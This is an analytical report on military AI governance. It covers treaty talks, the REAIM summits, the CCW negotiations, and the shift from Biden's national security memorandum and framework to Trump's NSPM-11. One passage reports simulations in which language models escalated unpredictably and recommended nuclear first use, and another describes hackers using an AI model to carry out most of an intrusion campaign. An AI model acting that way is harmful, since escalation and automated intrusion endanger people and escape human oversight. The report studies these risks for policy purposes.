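A treaty also offers an answer to Payne's question, because it restricts a government's rivals too, while a national policy restricts only the government that adopts it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, has said governments are caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", each reluctant to accept restrictions that its adversaries might not. Binding mutual rules are the usual solution, but they work only if each side can detect cheating or has some other reason to comply. Verification is therefore the hardest problem for treaty supporters. They also have to explain how a treaty on autonomous weapons would protect people from an officer who kills on software's advice, since most of the proposals do not cover that software.

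### Strategic risks

Rosen spent much of the Just Security podcast discussing dangers that rules for individual weapons would not address. She named escalation, the inability of allies to operate together, and the erosion of limits on the use of force.

AI can speed up a crisis, leaving leaders little time to think, and make an opponent's intentions harder to read. A warning system might mistake troops sent to show resolve for troops preparing to attack. Rosen also cited simulations in which language models escalated unpredictably and sometimes recommended using nuclear weapons first. A state whose forces have done something terrible could claim that someone else had tampered with its AI, leaving the victim unsure whom to punish.

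Better predictions could be dangerous too. Rosen imagines a time when Western governments know months ahead that Vladimir Putin will invade a country, and he knows that they know. This might deter him, or it might tempt one side to strike first. International law permits self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments extend this to an attack that is about to happen. Rosen especially worries that a state could use an AI prediction to stretch "about to happen" to several months. She expects that the state would cite intelligence without mentioning the AI.

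This would be reckless even with a good model. If two out of 100 tense standoffs were going to end in an invasion, a model that caught both and raised a false alarm in only one in ten of the others would produce about 12 alarms, ten of them false. A government that attacked after every alarm would start about five unnecessary wars for each invasion it prevented. It might never learn of its mistake, because nobody could show that the other side would not have invaded.

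During the war on terror, different readings of international law sometimes hampered joint operations between the United States and its European partners, including drone strikes. Rosen expects similar disagreements to hamper operations that use AI. If American software proposes a target and a European ally's lawyers cannot find out how it was chosen, the ally may have to refuse to take part. The shared rules of engagement and legal reviews Rosen proposes would reduce such disputes, so governments have a practical reason to adopt them even if they care little about global norms.

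Rosen worries that AI will make wars easier to start, as she believes drones did, and also faster and larger. In her view, the stricter protections of international human rights law should apply outside armed conflict. If states treat more and more operations as war, the looser rules of international humanitarian law will become normal. She adds that AI "democratizes" power by giving companies and terrorist groups new tools. This is compatible with her 2023 warning about concentrated power, which was mainly about who can train the models.

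### Autonomous cyber agents

Rosen discussed attribution and speed again in Just Security's January 2026 round-up, this time for AI agents that find weaknesses in computer networks, plan an intrusion and carry it out with little human help. These agents can change tactics as they go and hide where they came from, so a government may not know whom to deter or punish. They can also scout a network and break in within minutes, before a human supervisor has time to weigh the decision.

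Rosen pointed to GTG-1002, a hacking campaign disclosed in 2025. In the same round-up, her co-author Teddy Nemeroff wrote that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had targeted about 30 organisations and compromised only a handful, but had shown that AI could do 80 to 90% of the work. The case is less worrying for attribution than Rosen's argument suggests, because investigators identified the hackers. The hackers had used a model from Anthropic, which could examine its own records. Hackers who run an open model on their own computers leave no such records with a supplier.

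In 2024 Rosen wanted governments to concentrate on specific uses, but she later concluded that they should regulate the underlying capabilities of autonomous systems rather than write separate rules for each sector. The two approaches can work together if they apply at different stages. Before anyone deploys an agent that can break into networks unaided, a capability rule could require its developer to test it, log its actions and provide a way to stop it, whether the buyer is a bank or an army. A rule on use could then forbid the army to attack a hospital with it. Capability rules suit dangers that spread easily between sectors, but they cannot determine whether a particular attack is lawful.

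### REAIM without the great powers

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, about five months late. Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the outcome, called Pathways to Action, at the summit. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by two researchers in Singapore, notes that at least one of those two countries supported every earlier REAIM document.

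The new text is closer to what Rosen asked for. It invites REAIM participants to keep audit trails, train officers before they use a system, share their methods of legal review and help poorer states. It also says they should consider appointing an official to coordinate responsible use across government, which might bring in the intelligence agencies. The text now states that decision-support systems should support human judgement, not replace it. But the paragraph on legal reviews still refers to "weapons, means, and methods of warfare", so a government can still argue that targeting software doesn't need a legal review.

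REAIM may have lost support by adding more detail. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. In Seoul, her colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli had warned that going too fast could drive countries away. Tension between Washington and Europe also made some delegations hesitate, so the fall from 61 endorsements to 45 can't be attributed to detail alone. Even with the added detail, the document contained no commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, according to RSIS. The Blueprint had included that commitment, one of the more demanding ideas, and an expert commission set up through REAIM had recommended a binding agreement on it.

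The American refusal also weakens Rosen's explanation of the Seoul result. If values were the main division between democracies and authoritarian states, the United States should have stayed with the other democracies. A change of president was enough to change its position, and Rosen had warned in 2023 that policy guidance could be reversed in the same way.

### The Geneva talks

Most states supported treaty negotiations in 2026, but the states that mattered most did not all agree. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to move to negotiations on autonomous weapons. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had already drawn up a plan for 15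 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, to produce a draft treaty by 2028.

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, however, so any one of them can block a decision. They met in Geneva from 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter account from an advocacy group that favours a treaty, describes how the plan was scaled back. At first, a clear majority backed a binding protocol. By the early hours of Saturday 21 November, its supporters were offering instead to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been dropped.

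The parties therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) gives the details of the deal. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the agreement a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. The wording is slightly stronger than the previous mandate, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument. But the United States and Russia can each still veto the result. The three years Guterres gave governments in 2023 have run out, and he leaves office at the end of December.

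Rosen's August 2024 forecast that a treaty was unlikely has so far been correct, though the voluntary approach she preferred lost support in the same year. Løvold thinks that states that want binding rules will now have to make them outside the CCW. Governments did this in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines after the CCW's parties had failed to. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could begin with the states that voted in October for negotiations. Unless its drafters widened its scope, armies could still use software that recommends targets for a human to approve.

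## The US National Security Memorandum on AI and its replacement

On 24 October 2024, President Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI that set rules for US government agencies. President Trump rescinded and replaced it on 5 June 2026. Rosen welcomed Biden's version but objected that it left agencies to police themselves. Trump's version gives them even more freedom, at least until officials settle the details.

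### The Memorandum and the Framework

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) called for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, use it for national security with appropriate safeguards, and promote international rules for it. To support that lead, the memorandum required agencies to help bring in foreign AI experts and speed up permits for data centres. Biden went further on data centres in a January 2025 executive order, which Rosen and Clara Apt explained for Just Security.

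Most of the safeguards were in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), published the same day as the Memorandum. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* notes that the Memorandum focused on the most advanced general-purpose models, while the Framework applied to all kinds of AI.

The Framework prohibited agencies from using AI to target people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights, to make the final decision on an asylum claim, or to remove humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only after rigorous testing and with oversight by trained staff.

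Other uses were "high-impact", and agencies could go ahead with them if they followed minimum safeguards. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, human rights, safety or other listed interests. That definition would ordinarily have covered software that recommends targets, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover. An agency might still have argued that the software was only one input among many.

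### A high-impact use, step by step

Suppose an intelligence agency uses software to search phone and travel records for suspected terrorists, and the software flags a man in Ohio. The Framework presumed this use to be high-impact, because the man could lose his job or his liberty as a result. It prohibited using software designed to flag people only for attending protests, but the prohibition might not have applied if the software also counted a phone call to a known suspect.

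Before using the software, the agency had to assess its benefits and risks, show that it suited the task better than the alternatives, and check the quality of its data. It also had to test the software in realistic conditions and, where feasible, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. Comparing error rates between groups might reveal that the software often mistook people with common Arabic surnames for one another. The agency had to train operators, guard against automation bias and make clear who was accountable. It then had to monitor the software in use and include it in an annual inventory for the president's national security adviser.

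The agency might fear an attack and want to start using the system before it has finished testing. Its chief AI officer could waive the test, after consulting civil liberties staff or other relevant officials, if testing would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to give written reasons specific to that system, tell the agency's leaders immediately, and tell the department head and national security adviser within three days. A waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed. Departments also had to publish the total number of waivers each year. Safeguards that the officer had not waived still applied, and no waiver could permit a prohibited use.

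### Rosen's assessment

The day after the Memorandum's release, Just Security published a round-up of expert comments, *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, in which Rosen called the release "a watershed moment". Agencies had been following a patchwork of rules, possibly with different data and technology, and she thought a government-wide framework was a crucial first step towards fixing that.

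The Framework addressed part of her worry about errors that pass between agencies. It prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI without warning readers. In the earlier example of a phone wrongly labelled as a courier's, such a warning could have prompted the second agency to check the label. But an analyst who added a little evidence of his own might have left the warning off. The patchwork also remained, since each department still wrote its own guidance and only had to try to harmonise it with the others'.

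Rosen mainly criticized the Memorandum for letting agencies grant themselves waivers without oversight by a mandatory outside board, which she said would leave them to assess themselves. She welcomed its protection for whistleblowers but did not consider this a substitute for oversight.

Rosen described the "covered agencies" that could grant waivers as the intelligence community. The White House definition also included any other agency, except the Executive Office of the President, that used AI as part of a national security system. The Pentagon could therefore grant itself waivers too, including for targeting software, so the problem was larger than Rosen indicated.

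She also misread a passage on "additional safeguards". She thought it required soldiers and intelligence officers to apply extra safeguards, and considered this important because they already used AI in targeting. The passage actually protected them as employees, for example when a sergeant's promotion depended on an algorithm. It did not protect civilians whose homes software had put on a target list.

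The rules on waivers were stricter than her comment suggests. She wrote about the Framework as if it were still to come, and did not mention the written reasons, the time limit or the three-day deadline. Some details would also have left the agencies, because civil liberties officers had to describe every waiver in the reports that a 2007 law requires them to send to Congress and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog.

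Even so, Rosen's objection holds. An agency could grant a waiver without outside approval, and Congress might not learn of it until months later. The Framework also gave chief AI officers conflicting jobs. Each officer was supposed to promote AI within the agency, could carry out the independent evaluation of a system, and decided whether to waive the safeguards. Waivers may have been rare. The Department of Defense (2024) reported none under parallel rules for AI outside national security systems, but it may have had more reason to seek them for secret or urgent work.

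Rosen also criticised the speech in which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the Memorandum at the National Defense University. Sullivan spoke of winning "the competition for the 21st century", which she thought would make agreement with China harder. She recalled another speech there more than a decade earlier, evidently President Obama's 2013 speech on drones, when officials had also believed they could control a new technology without sacrificing their values. Biden and Xi Jinping still reached one agreement weeks after Sullivan spoke, affirming that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

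### What the other experts wanted

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, made more specific proposals in the same round-up. She calls national security AI a "double black box" because opaque algorithms operate inside secretive agencies. She wanted Congress to find out how agencies were carrying out the Memorandum, and she wanted the National Security Council to lead a joint review of high-impact operations.

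A joint review would catch the compounding errors Rosen describes better than a separate review in each agency, because the people who labelled the courier's phone would have to explain the label to those planning to act on it. The reviewers could never examine 1,000 targets a day, but they could examine the software before a war began.

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, was more concerned that the public would not know which programmes fell under which rules. She was waiting to see how much the annual reports would reveal, but noted that similar reports had often been sanitised. She suggested that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could provide outside oversight. That became much harder in January 2025, when Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members and left it without a quorum.

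Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that people harmed by these systems would receive no notice and have little recourse. The Framework suggested that agencies set up ways to handle complaints, but people who didn't know about the software would be unlikely to complain about it.

Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried more about doing too little with AI. He argued that China would not respect American limits, and wanted officials to keep checking whether the Framework unduly restricted useful applications. Regular review makes sense because an unreliable tool may be much better a year later. But Patel found most of the prohibitions very narrow, which suggests that few useful applications were at risk.

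Patel and Pugh both warned that a new administration might drop the Memorandum. Trump won the election on 5 November.

### Rosen's forecasts for Trump

In Just Security's *The AI Presidency*, published on 16 December 2024, Rosen wrote that change under Trump might be "more evolutionary than revolutionary". Agencies had built up procedures that would be hard to dismantle even though they were not law, and Trump's first administration had issued its own orders on safe and trustworthy AI.

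On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as he had promised during the campaign. But he left the national security Memorandum in place for more than 16 months, so Rosen's forecast held up fairly well until June 2026, when he rescinded the Memorandum in a single sentence. She had overestimated how much protection established procedures offer when a president decides to remove the policy behind them.

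She also expected rules for particular uses of AI, fewer reporting requirements and more freedom for companies to regulate themselves. The administration removed reporting requirements, but in defence it gave companies less freedom to set limits, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. But Rosen was right that the government would buy much more AI for national security. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

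Her forecast on China was less accurate. She expected Trump to expand Biden's export controls on AI technology and close the loopholes that had let China evade them. In April 2025 the administration blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a relatively weak AI chip, but it reversed that decision in the summer. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% cut.

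Rosen had described technology companies' growing influence over Trump, but assumed it would come with a harder line on China. A harder line conflicts with chipmakers' interests, because China is a large market for them. An administration that listens to industry may want to beat China in AI and still sell it the hardware.

Rosen warned that "America First" might become "America Alone". She argued that refusing to cooperate would weaken US alliances, alienate the Global South and give China more influence over AI governance. But her own figures suggest why allies might stay even if they resent Washington's policy. The European Union and Britain together attracted $9.5 billion in AI investment in a year, compared with about $66 billion in the United States, a gap that could leave them dependent on American models.

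So far the warning has come partly true. The United States has declined to endorse international declarations that many of its allies supported, including the 2026 REAIM text. But China did not endorse that text either, so it has not always taken the lead when the United States stayed out.

### The Paris summit

Rosen had called the February 2025 AI summit in Paris a litmus test of whether Trump would cooperate with China to a limited extent. The result was discouraging. About 60 countries, including China and India, supported a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

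Rosen told the Just Security podcast that AI security seemed to be "the new AI safety". AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, whether through accidents, misuse or unintended behaviour. AI security means protecting the systems themselves from theft and attack. A targeting program can be secure from spies and work as designed but still list the wrong houses, which is a safety failure. Rosen said the word "safety" had become politicised, but both parties in Washington could still support security. She welcomed the attention to security but did not want safety to be neglected as a result.

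Later events support her reading. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name. Justin Hendrix, another contributor to the October round-up, counted 45 uses of "safety" in Biden's Memorandum. The word does not appear in Trump's replacement, which does define "AI security".

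Rosen also said in the podcast that safety, security and ethics "unlock" innovation. Sullivan had made a similar case for the Memorandum, arguing that officials are slower to use a system they lack confidence in. CSIS added that clear rules help staff who would otherwise avoid AI for fear of unknowingly breaking a regulation.

Rosen offered no evidence of how often this happens, and safeguards can also cause delay. A clear rule lets an analyst start sooner if she is avoiding a translation tool because nobody has told her whether it is allowed. But a rule that requires a four-month test delays an analyst whose tool already works. The test may still be worth the wait because it prevents mistakes, but its defenders should not promise that it will also save time.

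### What NSPM-11 changed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds Biden's Memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the Framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it. According to the fact sheet, the old Memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and made the armed forces dangerously dependent on single suppliers.

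The complaint about burdens has some basis, since the Framework required a good deal of testing and paperwork for each high-impact use. But the fact sheet does not identify any project delayed by these requirements. The complaint about suppliers is harder to accept, because Biden's Memorandum told officials to promote competition and make it easier for new companies to win contracts.

Experts disagree about how much has changed. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz sees "more continuity than change". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from careful governance to rapid adoption. The privacy group EPIC says the new memorandum pays "lip service" to rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on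 AI* (2026).

Horowitz is right about the general principles. NSPM-11 still requires agencies to test AI systems, train staff, obey the law and hold commanders responsible. It prohibits unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor free speech. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote the other half of the article. He thinks NSPM-11 brings testing in-house, whereas Biden relied on a civilian standards body. But the 2024 Memorandum already left agencies to do their own testing of the systems they meant to use, so NSPM-11 changes testing less than Nguyen suggests.

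NSPM-11 does not list high-impact uses or require a comparison of benefits and risks, an annual inventory or a check for different error rates between groups. It also omits most of the Framework's prohibitions, including the one on removing humans from decisions about nuclear weapons. Congress had separately endorsed human control of nuclear weapons in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which Trump cannot rescind by memorandum.

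NSPM-11 does not mention international law or human rights either, although Biden's Memorandum required agencies to respect both. Treaties that bind the United States still apply, but the new text focuses on the rights of Americans. It also calls for reliable AI, meaning AI that performs "as required, without failure". A program that consistently identified the home of every junior fighter could meet that standard even if strikes on those homes killed many neighbours.

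The only waivers in NSPM-11 concern contracts. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, for example by keeping the power to disable a system that the armed forces depend on. An agency may waive this requirement for up to a year if it tells the White House within 30 days. Oddly, the memorandum requires agencies to report these waivers but not skipped safety tests.

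Some of Biden's structure may still return. NSPM-11 called for a new policy on AI in national security systems by 3 September 2026. The policy is to include reporting requirements and be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, which still require chief AI officers. The government does not appear to have published the policy, and NSPM-11 does not require it to. The memorandum also ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. That revision was still pending in July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed it. Unless the new policy or the revised directive covers software that recommends targets, the gap that the Framework had narrowed will widen again.

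Neither president created the outside oversight board that Rosen wanted. Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits on AI in national security and write the main safeguards into law. Horowitz sees continuity but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI, and also wants Congress to pay close attention.

Recent findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, support them. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials also told the GAO that AI weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always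 followed, report shows*.

The staff shortage came before NSPM-11. Biden's Framework was still in force that February, and agencies had been required to follow its minimum safeguards only since April 2025. Trump's repeal may therefore have removed less protection in practice than a comparison of the two texts suggests. The public learned about the empty posts from auditors who answer to Congress, not from the agencies' own reports.
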